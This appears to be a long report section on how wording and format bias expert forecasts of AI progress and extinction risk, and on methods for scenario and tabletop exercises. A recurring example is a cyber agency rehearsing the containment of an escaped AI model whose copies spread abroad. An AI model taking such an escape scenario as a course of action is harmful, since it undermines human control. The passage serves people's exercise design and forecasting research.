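Both formats also produce impossible answers. Some of Zhu's participants put their values in the wrong order. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 196 people gave lower probabilities for later dates, although an event is at least as likely to have happened by a later date as by an earlier one. Even people with a good deal of mathematical training make these errors, so an organiser should check for them in any group.

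### Every task or every occupation

Changing the description of the event produces a much larger gap. Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

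| Survey | Every task, 50% likely by | Every occupation, 50% likely by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but respondents placed it many decades later.

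The two questions were not quite equivalent, though, and Grace and colleagues list several differences. Only the people forecasting tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. If a respondent without that instruction sees a 20 per cent chance of a disruption that stops AI for good, their overall chance of full automation reaches 50 per cent only when the chance without disruption reaches 62.5 per cent (0.8 × 62.5 = 50). That would make the forecast date later, but it seems unlikely to account for most of a 69-year gap.

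The people forecasting occupations had also just answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a job that machines can't do may well give a later date for all jobs. Some respondents may also have thought that an occupation involves more than its separate tasks, or imagined employers actually replacing people despite the instruction about feasibility.

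Framing therefore probably explains a good part of the gap, but the comparison can't show how much, because the description, the assumption and the earlier questions all changed together. A designer who sets an exercise at the arrival of human-level AI could cite the same 2023 survey to justify either 2047 or 2116.

Small changes in the threshold can matter too. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median respondent thought it 50 per cent likely that AI could do half of them in 10 years, 90 per cent of them in 25 years and 99 per cent of them in 50 years. Raising the threshold from 90 to 99 per cent therefore doubled the forecast time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also point out that AI might do half of a lawyer's tasks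 without replacing the lawyer.

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues used an easier definition, covering more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks instead of every task, but did not get an earlier date. Their 50 per cent date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 survey when they combined its answers in the same way. Perhaps people pay attention to a threshold mainly when they see several side by side, as Gruetzemacher's respondents did. Or researchers may have become more cautious between 2016 and 2019, cancelling out the effect of the easier definition. When Zhang and colleagues asked 49 people from the 2016 survey about the old definition again, their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people this could be chance.

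Some changes of wording barely affect the answers, but an organiser cannot tell in advance which changes will matter. In 2023, Grace and colleagues added work on bias and fairness to a list of examples of AI safety research, and respondents' views on how much priority AI safety research deserved hardly changed.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started a regular panel on AI made up of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

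The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's two-step question on AGI. Panellists first gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did. The experts' median answers were 80 per cent and 2050.

The experts' 50 per cent year, 2050, applies only to the 80 per cent of cases in which AGI arrives. For someone who held exactly the median views, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent a hurried reader will assume. The experts' 75 per cent year was 2065, which gives an overall chance of 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 per cent, by that year. The overall chance therefore passes 50 per cent around 2057.

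The two steps solve a problem in the older surveys. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the curves fitted to those surveys' answers assume the event will certainly happen one day. The curves therefore misrepresent anyone who thinks it may never happen.

The people who write the questions can misread the answers. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first report on the panel because it had misinterpreted a question in which panellists predicted one another's answers, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. A prediction of how the panel will answer can differ from the probability of the event itself. Suppose everyone on a panel thinks rapid progress has a 30 per cent chance, and expects the whole panel to agree in 2030 on whether it happened. The share of panellists who then say "yes" will be either zero or 100 per cent. A panellist asked for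 the most likely share should answer zero, despite thinking the chance of rapid progress is 30 per cent.

### How the forecasts have fared

Most of the forecasts that can now be checked predicted slower progress than occurred. In 2016, researchers gave AI a 50 per cent chance of being able to produce mathematics worthy of top journals, routinely and on its own, in about 43 years. In 2023, the corresponding estimate was 27 years for solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, without further human input. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

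Less than a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. When asked which kinds of job would be among the last that machines could do, the 2023 respondents had named computing and mathematical jobs most often.

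The format of a question affects how easy it is to see such a miss. Someone who gave a 60 per cent chance of the event happening by 2040 will get a fairly good score even though it came 14 years before the deadline, because the answer doesn't show whether they expected it in 2027 or in 2039. The error is plain if they were instead asked for the year by which the event was 50 per cent likely, and answered 2050. One early event could be luck, since any forecaster should sometimes be surprised, but many events have come early.

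In spring 2026, the institute's panel forecast the length of software task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. The benchmark comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and measures a task's length by the time it takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of task AI completes half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80 per cent measure kept that pace, it would have reached about 12 hours by early December, whereas the median expert had expected 8 hours in 2030.

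The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a broader check. From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But both underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the superforecasters underestimated it more, and language models did much better than they had expected on standard tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems.

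Fixed-probability questions produce earlier dates, so they have probably been less wrong about AI so far. They wouldn't be better in every field, though. The tournament's participants expected too much progress in climate technology, so earlier dates would have made those forecasts worse. Researchers could properly test which format is more accurate for AI by using the 39 narrower tasks in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues randomised the format for those too, so anyone with the data could compare how accurate each group's forecasts were for the tasks that AI has since mastered.

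### From 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million

The largest effect of wording in this field is on estimates of the probability of human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that, in the persuasion tournament, the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5 per cent for extinction from any cause and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI.

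In a follow-up, the institute questioned members of the same sample differently. The participants first read ten examples of known odds, including those of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk. The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

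The first figure for extinction is 750,000 times the second. An official who multiplied each by a world population of 8 billion would expect 400 million deaths from the first and about 530 from the second. The same graduates' answers could therefore be used to justify a vast programme of prevention or almost none.

The follow-up changed two things together, so nobody can say which one caused the fall:

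| | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5% | Not tested |
| Ten examples of known odds | Not tested | 1 in 15 million |

The examples may have acted as anchors, since the median answer is not far from the odds of becoming president. But the format could also have had a large effect. People who answer in percentages tend to write whole numbers, so someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely may write 1 per cent, whereas odds remind people of lotteries and make "1 in a million" easy to write. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". If odds make the same risk sound larger, someone who wants to express "hardly any risk" has to choose a bigger X. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to test the two missing combinations, for instance by giving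 one group the same rare examples as percentages and another group odds with common examples, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. The graduates were also answering for the second time, which may have affected their answers.

An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the tournament's own participants were probably less affected, because most of the experts already had considered views about these risks and superforecasters are used to converting odds into percentages. This is plausible, but one reader replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI was 0.38 per cent. If the new format lowered it by a factor of only 1,000, it would be about 1 in 260,000.

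The 2023 survey offers some indirect evidence about experts. Grace and colleagues gave each of three random groups a different question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power:

- People asked about "future AI advances" as the cause gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.
- People asked about humans' inability to control future AI gave a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 19.4 per cent.
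- People asked about "future AI advances" within the next 100 years gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 14.4 per cent.

These differences are much smaller than the one among the graduates. But every group answered in percentages and none read examples of rare events, so the survey did not test what had affected the graduates' answers. The survey's answers are also slightly contradictory, because they were higher for extinction from losing control of AI than for extinction from AI advances in general, which includes it. The higher answers fit the fault-tree experiments, in which people gave more weight to causes that somebody had named.

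Respondents who had thought more about the subject gave a higher median probability of extinction, 9 per cent compared with 5 per cent. Grace and colleagues therefore doubt that more examples would radically lower experts' answers. This is weak evidence because, as they point out, people who are already worried are more likely to have thought about the subject.

Later work has addressed parts of the problem. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes the institute's plans to find and test better ways of eliciting low probabilities. It notes that people mostly treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight once asked about them. If so, even a perfectly worded question will change the belief it is meant to measure. In another approach, people compare two outcomes at a time and say which is likelier and by how much, and researchers calculate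 the probabilities from these ratios. In two experiments this was more accurate than asking for probabilities directly. However, the events were ordinary ones, such as a sunny day on which the stock market rises, and researchers can't check forecasts of human extinction in the same way.

### Disagreement under the same wording

Experts who answer the same question in the same format can still disagree widely, so wording cannot explain every difference between them. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group were specialists, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. Together they looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Neither group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 moved much. At the end,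 it was 20 per cent for the concerned group and 0.12 per cent for the sceptics.

The concerned group's figure is more than 160 times the sceptics'. Both groups had the same definition and a long time to discuss it, so misunderstanding the question is probably not the main reason for the gap. The size of the gap is less certain, because the sceptics' answer is well below 1 per cent, where the answer format seems to matter most. If asked for odds, they might have said 1 in 800 or 1 in 8 million. The institute also chose these people because they disagreed, so their disagreement doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

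The tournament had a similar result. Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. Yet those most and least worried about AI largely agreed in their forecasts for 45 shorter-term indicators. This suggests they disagreed mainly about the consequences of the progress both groups expected, and a better definition of AI would not settle that disagreement.

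Recruitment may explain part of the difference between experts and superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Some people may see more danger everywhere, or use larger numbers for the same degree of worry. An organiser can use careful wording to reduce differences in how people use numbers, but not differences in how much danger they see.

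### Writing and splitting a numerical question

Suppose a labour ministry wants to ask 30 experts, "How likely is it that AI will soon replace office workers?" The experts could each have a different date in mind for "soon", and "replace" could refer to what AI can do or to what employers decide.

The ministry should first describe an event that an outsider could check, and say who will check it. In the persuasion tournament, the answer to one question depended on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, so participants had to forecast Bostrom's opinion as well as the technology. The ministry could instead publish a list of 200 office tasks and name an independent laboratory to test AI systems on them each year.

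It should then separate what AI can do from what employers do with it:

1. How likely is it that, by the end of 2035, an AI system on general sale will do at least 90 per cent of the listed tasks as well as a typical office worker, at no greater cost?
2. If that happens, how likely is it that office employment in 2040 will be at least a fifth lower than in 2026?
3. If it does not happen, how likely is the same fall in employment?

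An expert who answers 70, 40 and 10 per cent is committed to an overall chance of 31 per cent (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1). Organisers can easily forget the third question, but it is needed because office jobs could disappear for other reasons, or because of an AI system that does only 80 per cent of the tasks. If the expert gives a very different figure when asked directly about the fall in employment, the organisers can ask which answer they would change. Two or three steps are usually enough. A long chain brings back the problem of Tversky and Kahneman's marbles, and a long list of separate causes can inflate the total.

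With several hundred respondents, the ministry could ask half of them the first question and the other half for the years in which the chance reaches 10, 50 and 90 per cent, with "never" as a permitted answer. With only 30, a difference between the halves could easily be due to chance, so it is better to ask everyone in both formats, with other questions in between, and return contradictory answers to the respondents for revision. For example, someone who gives 70 per cent by the end of 2035 but names 2041 as the 50 per cent year has to revise one of the two. The ministry can decide separately whether the experts should also see and discuss one another's answers, as in the Delphi method.

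The order of the questions also matters. If the ministry asks about receptionists and accountants first, the experts will have those jobs in mind when they reach the general question. To avoid this, the ministry can put the general question first, or randomize the order if there are enough experts. Questions about what other experts think belong in a separate block with a clear heading, and the report should never present those answers as the experts' own forecasts.

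An answer box that accepts only whole percentages cannot record a probability between zero and 1 per cent, so people should be able to enter decimals and see the same figure as a frequency, such as "0.02%, or 2 in 10,000". *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* also recommends showing a figure in more than one format, and advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. If the organisers provide examples of known risks, these should range from common to very rare, and some respondents should see no examples. If the possible outcomes are mutually exclusive, the form should show a running total to help respondents make their answers add up to 100 per cent.

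To follow opinion over time, the ministry should ask the same people exactly the same questions again. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with a question about AI's impact on society by 2040, using a scale on which the top level, 10, is an impact comparable to the rise of humans. Over nine months, the average expected level rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. A change in wording cannot explain the rise, since the question and the people stayed the same.

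The report should print every question in full and give the results for each question format before any average. A designer who uses one of the dates in an exercise can then write "2040 when researchers named the year, 2057 when they named the probability" in the briefing, so players will know how much the premise depends on the question format.

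## Practices that reduce anchoring

Telling players that a briefing may anchor them does little to protect them. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler and Strack, 2000) describes an earlier experiment in which explicitly warning people about the effect and its direction did not reduce the anchor's influence. Detailed information did not protect people either. In another study, experienced estate agents inspected a house and read all the usual facts about it, but their valuations still differed by more than $7,000, almost 10 per cent of the house's value, depending on the listing price they saw.

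Framing seems easier to correct than anchoring. In *Behavioral Public HR*, Cantarelli, Belle and Belardinelli (2020) used an educational intervention to remove the effects of framing and social pressure on nursing staff's decisions. But *Designing to Debias*, by Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, reports that the intervention did not overcome anchoring.

More promising practices give people a task, such as writing down an answer before they see the anchor or thinking of reasons why the anchor may be wrong. Most of the experiments were on other subjects, including used cars, staff appraisals and transport planning. RAND and the Centre for Future Generations have used backcasting and systematic scenario building for AI, but neither measured whether these methods reduced anchoring.

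### Private answers before the briefing

Organisers can ask players for their judgements before the exercise influences them. For example, a national cyber agency might want to practise its first 48 hours after a company reports an escaped model. A few days before the session, and before sending out the briefing, the organisers send each player three or four questions, such as how many hours the agency would have in which to contain the model. Each player answers alone. The organisers keep the answers anonymous and repeat the questions word for word after play.

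In several formal elicitation protocols, experts answer individually before they see anyone else's answers. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, an organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers in one or more further rounds, usually without meeting. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts answer privately, discuss why their answers differ and answer privately again. The organiser then combines the second answers, usually by averaging them. The Sheffield protocol instead ends with a judgement the group agrees on. IDEA probably suits a tabletop exercise best, because the players meet anyway and their private second answers preserve disagreements that an agreed figure would hide.

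For each question, IDEA also has experts give the lowest plausible value first, then the highest, then their best estimate, and finally their confidence that the true value lies within the range. Starting with the extremes makes them imagine both a fast and a slow outcome before settling on an estimate. If they start with a best estimate, they may anchor on it and add only a little on each side.

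Experts choose different levels of confidence, so the organiser stretches or shrinks their ranges to a common level before comparing them. If L, B and U are the lowest, best and highest values, C is the expert's confidence and S is the common level, then

adjusted low = B − (B − L) × S/C

adjusted high = B + (U − B) × S/C

If a player gives a low estimate of 6 hours, a best estimate of 20 and a high estimate of 48, with 70 per cent confidence in that range, scaling linearly to 90 per cent confidence widens the range to 2 to 56 hours. Linear scaling is only a convention, since people's uncertainty may not grow that way, but it keeps a narrow range held with little confidence from looking precise.

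Organisers can miss a lot if they don't collect answers privately, as field experiments in transport planning show. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes three workshops at which American agencies asked business executives, government planners and other experts about investments in roads, railways and ports. Before seeing any scenario, each expert stated in an online survey whether the agency should make each investment and, in the first two workshops, how confident they were. In the second workshop, at an ocean port, average confidence was 81 per cent both before and after the day's discussions, so comparing only the averages would have hidden the changes in 198 of the 285 individual judgements.

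This shows that private answers can reveal a shift, but it doesn't show that they can prevent one. Private answers may also reduce the influence of whoever speaks first. Mussweiler and Strack note that the first offer in a negotiation strongly influences the final agreement, and a player who has already written down a different number is partly protected from this influence. But the written answer could also become the player's own anchor. After working through a scenario in the first transport workshop, experts changed 36 per cent of the judgements they had been most certain about, compared with about 73 per cent of the rest. They may have had good reasons for their certainty, but it still seems wise to ask for ranges and not to show players their first answers before they give their second.

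The practice takes each player about ten minutes and uses no session time if the organisers also collect the second answers by email. Its main risk is that the questions reveal the scenario. If it matters that players don't expect a rogue AI, the organisers can mix in questions about ransomware, power failures and a strike at a data centre.

### Combining factors before writing a story

A designer who starts with a vivid story will tend to vary its details and keep its plot. In morphological analysis, designers write the stories last. They first list the uncertain factors, give each one a few possible values and form every combination. They then discard the combinations that make no sense and write stories about some of the rest.

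The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) built its AI scenarios this way. Its staff began with 25 factors that could change major policy decisions and reduced them to nine that were as independent as possible. They turned each factor into a yes-or-no question. One was whether AI could make AI research at least three times faster. Another was whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the European Union, had agreed on binding limits. The nine questions have 512 (2⁹) possible combinations of answers.

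The staff examined the factors two or three at a time and removed combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. The four exclusions CFG lists would leave 210 combinations. The staff then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten types of future, which later became five scenarios with different endings. This grouping depended on their judgement of which differences mattered to policymakers, so the method was less mechanical than a reader might assume from the count of 512.

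Its great advantage is that readers can dispute the exclusions, which players cannot do if they see only the finished stories. Any manageable set of scenarios needs some exclusions. CFG considered it unrealistic for the United States and China to race each other before AI could greatly speed up AI research, but governments can race towards something they only expect, and RAND's Two Moonshots opens with China doing roughly that. Another rule applies when there is no international agreement. It excludes any future in which one developer leads its competitors by at least a year but the leading American developer leads its Chinese rival by less than a year. Read literally, this leaves out a Chinese company with a year's lead over everyone. CFG also left public backlash out of the nine core factors because it works mainly through other factors, although AI companies are now rehearsing for a backlash.

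Twenty outside experts and senior fellows corrected at least one important assumption. CFG's staff had expected an AI arms race to lead to acute conflict, but some reviewers described a long standoff between cautious rivals instead, and CFG kept both endings. However, the reviewers were commenting on drafts, which may have anchored them. They might have suggested more endings if CFG had asked for their ideas before showing them its own. Two of them also belonged to the AI Futures Project, whose projections CFG used to estimate future computing power, so those two were unlikely to notice a mistake that both organisations shared.

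CFG's project ran from August 2024 to April 2025, but two people can do a small version in a morning. The cyber agency's designers might choose four questions:

- Is the company's report accurate?
- Does a person control the copies?
- Are most of the copies abroad?
- Does the press have the story?

These give 16 combinations. If the report is false, there are no copies to control or locate, so the eight false-alarm combinations reduce to two, one with press coverage and one without, leaving ten in total. The designers might choose a secret escape abroad that nobody controls and a false alarm already in the newspapers, because the agency would need almost opposite responses. They can't use this method to find factors that nobody listed, so a list from outsiders helps here too.

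### What several scenarios change

A second scenario requires a second briefing and either more hours or another group of players. The transport workshops give some idea of the benefits.

Phadnis and colleagues randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of professions in each group. Each group read and discussed its scenario. Its members then divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in that future, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. After lunch, everyone saw all the scenarios and compared the results. The experts completed the same private questionnaire before the workshop, after the single scenario and after the comparison.

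A single scenario shifted the experts' recommendations for the port. When they changed their judgement of an investment that was useful in their scenario, 63 per cent of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47 per cent of changes overall. For investments that were wasteful in the scenario, 69 per cent of the changes were against them, compared with 53 per cent overall. Yet the experts were judging what the port should build for the next 30 years, and the random assignment gave them no reason to think their own scenario was the most likely. An AI exercise with one scenario may well influence its players' preferences in the same way.

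The evidence has two weaknesses. The groups' own votes determined which investments counted as useful, so some of the shift may have come from the discussion rather than the story. There was also no control group, so some experts might have changed their answers simply because they answered twice.

Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on whether scenarios make people more or less confident. As Phadnis and colleagues recount, Paul Schoemaker found in 1993 that MBA students became less confident after working with scenarios, giving wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology students who used one or more scenarios became more confident in long-range forecasts, such as those of world population, than students who used none. Schoemaker's study had no control group, and his students knew more about what they were estimating,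 so either difference might explain the conflict. Confidence did not change overall in the two transport workshops that measured it.

Using several scenarios may do more to reduce framing bias. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias (Meissner and Wulf, 2013, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*). Someone with the bias might accept a plan described as keeping 200 of 600 jobs but reject the same plan described as losing 400. Scenario planning also had a more positive effect on decision quality than traditional strategy tools, but Phadnis and colleagues describe that measure as self-reported, so it mainly shows that the students felt they had decided well.

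These results can be compatible. A framing effect depends on one description directing people's attention. A second scenario describes the same choice differently, so the original wording should matter less. Confidence depends more on how well someone's reasons support their choice, and a new scenario can supply reasons on either side. Suppose ten players are each 80 per cent confident that the cyber agency should order a shutdown. After two scenarios, five find that the order works in both and become 90 per cent confident, while the other five find a serious flaw and fall to 70 per cent. The average is still 80 per cent, although every player's confidence has changed.

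Players may also switch to a plan that works in more of the scenarios and be as confident in it as they were in the old one. In the third transport workshop, recommendations for the least flexible option, a commitment to specific projects, fell from 65 to 50 per cent, while support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12 to 23 per cent. Phadnis and colleagues did not report confidence for this workshop, so it is a guess that players who switched stayed as confident as before.

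In *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, Derbyshire points to another possible reason: scenario planning deals with plausibility rather than probability. Players can accept that a false alarm could happen without deciding how likely it is, so they need not revise their confidence. Organisers should therefore not use average confidence to judge whether the scenarios helped. Asking which option each player now prefers, and why, is more useful.

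The study closest to a wargame is *Overcoming strategic persistence*, which used a simulation with several rounds. Players had to change strategy to succeed, and analysing multiple scenarios helped them do so, although the benefit depended on how well they had performed before. But *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* argues that scenario exercises can also reinforce the inertia they are meant to overcome, by triggering the ways people relieve the stress of a difficult decision. For example, a minister who sees two alarming futures and no acceptable response to either might postpone the decision.

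### RAND's two futures for 2045

In June 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute held a one-day workshop on AI that combined history with backcasting. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) explains that people in exercises about the future often remain anchored in the present. Backcasting encourages them to "anchor themselves in what might be a very different future". This replaces one anchor with another, which is a good reason to use more than one ending.

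The twelve participants included business leaders, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. They split into two groups, each given a different hopeful picture of 2045. In Rising Choir, an open-source AI tool lets billions of people take part directly in decisions, from local matters to international treaties, and robots do more than 95 per cent of daily tasks. In The Singularis, people with and without AI enhancements live in harmony, and everyone works about ten hours a week.

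Each group spent an hour imagining it had written a bestseller in 2045 about how AI had made this world possible. The organisers asked what had happened between 2025 and 2030, how later events had followed and which surprises had helped or hindered. A journalist then interviewed a spokesperson from each group as the book's author. Over lunch, historians presented three cases: machines that displaced workers, the booms and crashes that accompanied technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late 19th and early 20th centuries. The groups then reworked their accounts.

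Backcasting can reveal early decisions that officials might miss if they only asked what AI will probably do next year. The Singularis group, for example, imagined that patients would first demand AI enhancements as treatments for chronic illness and disability. Regulators would approve them, and the treatments would gradually give people abilities that no human had before. This scenario points to an early decision about where to draw the line between treatment and enhancement.

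Lempert and colleagues report that the discussions became broader in the afternoon. In the morning, the Rising Choir group spent much of its time disputing its scenario's assumptions. After lunch, it discussed how institutions built in the 20th century might need to change. The organisers thought the historical cases had helped, but they did not formally evaluate their effect. Participants had also received 30 pages on the cases before the workshop, so the morning does not show how they would have talked without them. By the afternoon, they had already raised their objections and heard from the other group, which could have broadened the discussion even without the cases. Lempert and colleagues suggest surveying participants before and after future workshops, and comparing workshops with and without the historical cases.

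Historical cases can themselves anchor participants. The closing discussion focused on monopolies and boom-and-bust investment, which the cases had covered, although the Rising Choir group had already raised the power of large technology companies that morning. After hearing about earlier industrial revolutions, the same group argued that AI would be less transformative than some people expect. The comparison makes this conclusion easy to reach, but experts' forecasts of AI have mostly underestimated progress. Designers who use history could add a case that supports the opposite conclusion, such as nuclear weapons, which changed relations between great powers within a few years.

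The organisers' first lesson for future workshops was to let participants create the scenarios. They had supplied both futures because the participants had no shared idea of a good future with AI and no time to develop one. Lempert and colleagues expect that participants' own scenarios would bring in more perspectives and increase their sense of ownership, but might extend the workshop from one day to two. The morning's disputes support this advice, since people are less likely to spend an hour attacking a scenario they wrote. But most of the participants had earlier connections with RAND or the Long Run Institute. A group like that may replace the organisers' assumptions with its own shared ones, so participant-made scenarios work best with a varied group.

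A version that takes less work is to use the advance questionnaire to ask each participant for one paragraph about a possible future, before anyone has seen a scenario. The organisers can then develop the two futures that differ most.

Both of RAND's endings were successes, and each group worked back from only one. Each group would learn more about which measures matter by explaining both a success and a failure. The cyber agency's players could start from "The agency contained the model within two days" and then from "The copies were still running a year later". For each ending, they would write the steps in reverse order, with a date and a responsible person beside each one. If the agency phones the data-centre owners in both accounts, the call does not explain the different outcomes. A tested way to verify the company's report would be worth examining if the agency has one only in the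 successful account.

This takes about half an hour for each ending. Players tend to make the chain of causes in their accounts too neat, so RAND's question about surprises is worth keeping. Players should not estimate the probability of either ending right afterwards, because imagining an event can make it seem more likely.

### Two reasons why the anchor may be wrong

Consider-the-opposite has the best evidence of any practice for reducing anchoring. After players see a number, and before they give their own estimates, each writes down reasons the number they saw might be wrong.

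Mussweiler and Strack tested this on 60 German car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter brought a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to their workplaces, pretended to be deciding whether to repair it, and asked what it was worth. He told some of them that he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks, and told others 5,000 marks. Half of the experts had to give reasons against that price before estimating the value. Nagtegaal and colleagues later ran an online version with 1,221 public managers and employees in Britain, who judged how quickly staff should answer citizens' emails and how well an employee had performed. The table shows the difference between the average answers after a high anchor and after a low one.

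| Judgement | Gap without reasons | Gap with reasons | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the car | 1,043 marks | 347 marks | 67% |
| Maximum days to answer an email | 20.0 days | 13.8 days | 31% |
| Employee's rating out of 100 | 18.6 points | 9.8 points | 47% |

The practice removed between a third and two thirds of the effect. The largest reduction came from the smallest experiment, which had only 15 people in each group, so the British figures are probably more reliable.

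Mussweiler and Strack explain anchoring through memory. When someone asks whether a car is worth 5,000 marks, people look for reasons why it might be, and those reasons are still the easiest to recall when they give their own estimate. Listing reasons against the price makes those easier to recall too.

Asking for more reasons is not always better. Nagtegaal and colleagues asked for only two because people they consulted found a third harder to think of. They cite an experiment on hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. Listing two reasons reduced the bias, but listing ten did not. Someone who struggles to find a tenth reason may conclude that the original figure was right.

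Arguing against an anchor can also push people too far. In a second experiment, Mussweiler and Strack asked 31 students to compare the chances of each of two German politicians with 20 or 80 per cent, and then to estimate those chances. Students who saw 80 per cent and listed three arguments against it gave lower answers, on average, than students who saw 20 per cent and listed three arguments for a higher chance. With about ten answers in each condition, this reversal could be luck. But the arguments influenced the answers whichever anchor the students had seen, so if an anchor is accurate, arguing against it may make the answers worse.

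To reduce anchoring, organisers can ask half of the players why a figure may be too high and the other half why it may be too low. Suppose the cyber agency's briefing states that it has 24 hours to contain the model. One player might write that the agency has longer, because few data centres have enough suitable chips to run a copy. Another might write that the agency has less time, because the model may have escaped days before the company noticed. The players then give their estimates privately and compare reasons. This takes about five minutes.

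These experiments all concerned numbers, and none involved AI or a group arguing about a crisis. Nagtegaal and colleagues point to other studies in which considering the opposite reduced framing effects and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Trying it on a list of options is therefore reasonable too, for example by asking for two ways the first option could make the crisis worse, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

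### Premortems and options outside the briefing

By the last half hour of an exercise, the group has usually settled on a plan, and anyone with doubts may hesitate to voice them. In a premortem, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, the facilitator tells the players to assume that the plan has failed and to explain why. Each player spends a few minutes alone writing down causes. They then take turns reading out one cause at a time, with the most senior person last, and the group decides what to change in the plan.

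The premortem makes criticism part of the task, so players can point out a flaw without seeming disloyal. The experiments on considering the opposite offer some indirect support. In one that Mussweiler and Strack summarise, people became less overconfident after listing arguments against their own answers. But they did this as individuals with no joint plan to defend, and they didn't have to explain a failure they had agreed to treat as certain.

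A premortem takes about 15 minutes. It fails when players offer causes that would fit any plan, such as poor communication, so the facilitator should ask who failed to tell whom and when. Players may also fail to question the briefing. If they all assume that the company's report is accurate, they may blame the failure entirely on slow decisions and missing powers. The designers can hold a separate premortem before the exercise, starting from the statement "A real incident happened a year later, and our exercise had prepared people for the wrong one." This directs attention to the exercise's premises while the designers can still change them.

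Players also need time for options that the organisers did not think of. The order of work matters more than a line marked "other" at the bottom of a list, which the fault-tree experiments suggest is not enough. Before anyone sees the staff's courses of action, each player writes down two of their own. The facilitator adds these to the staff's list without saying who wrote them. Later, the group spends ten minutes discussing only options that were not in the briefing.

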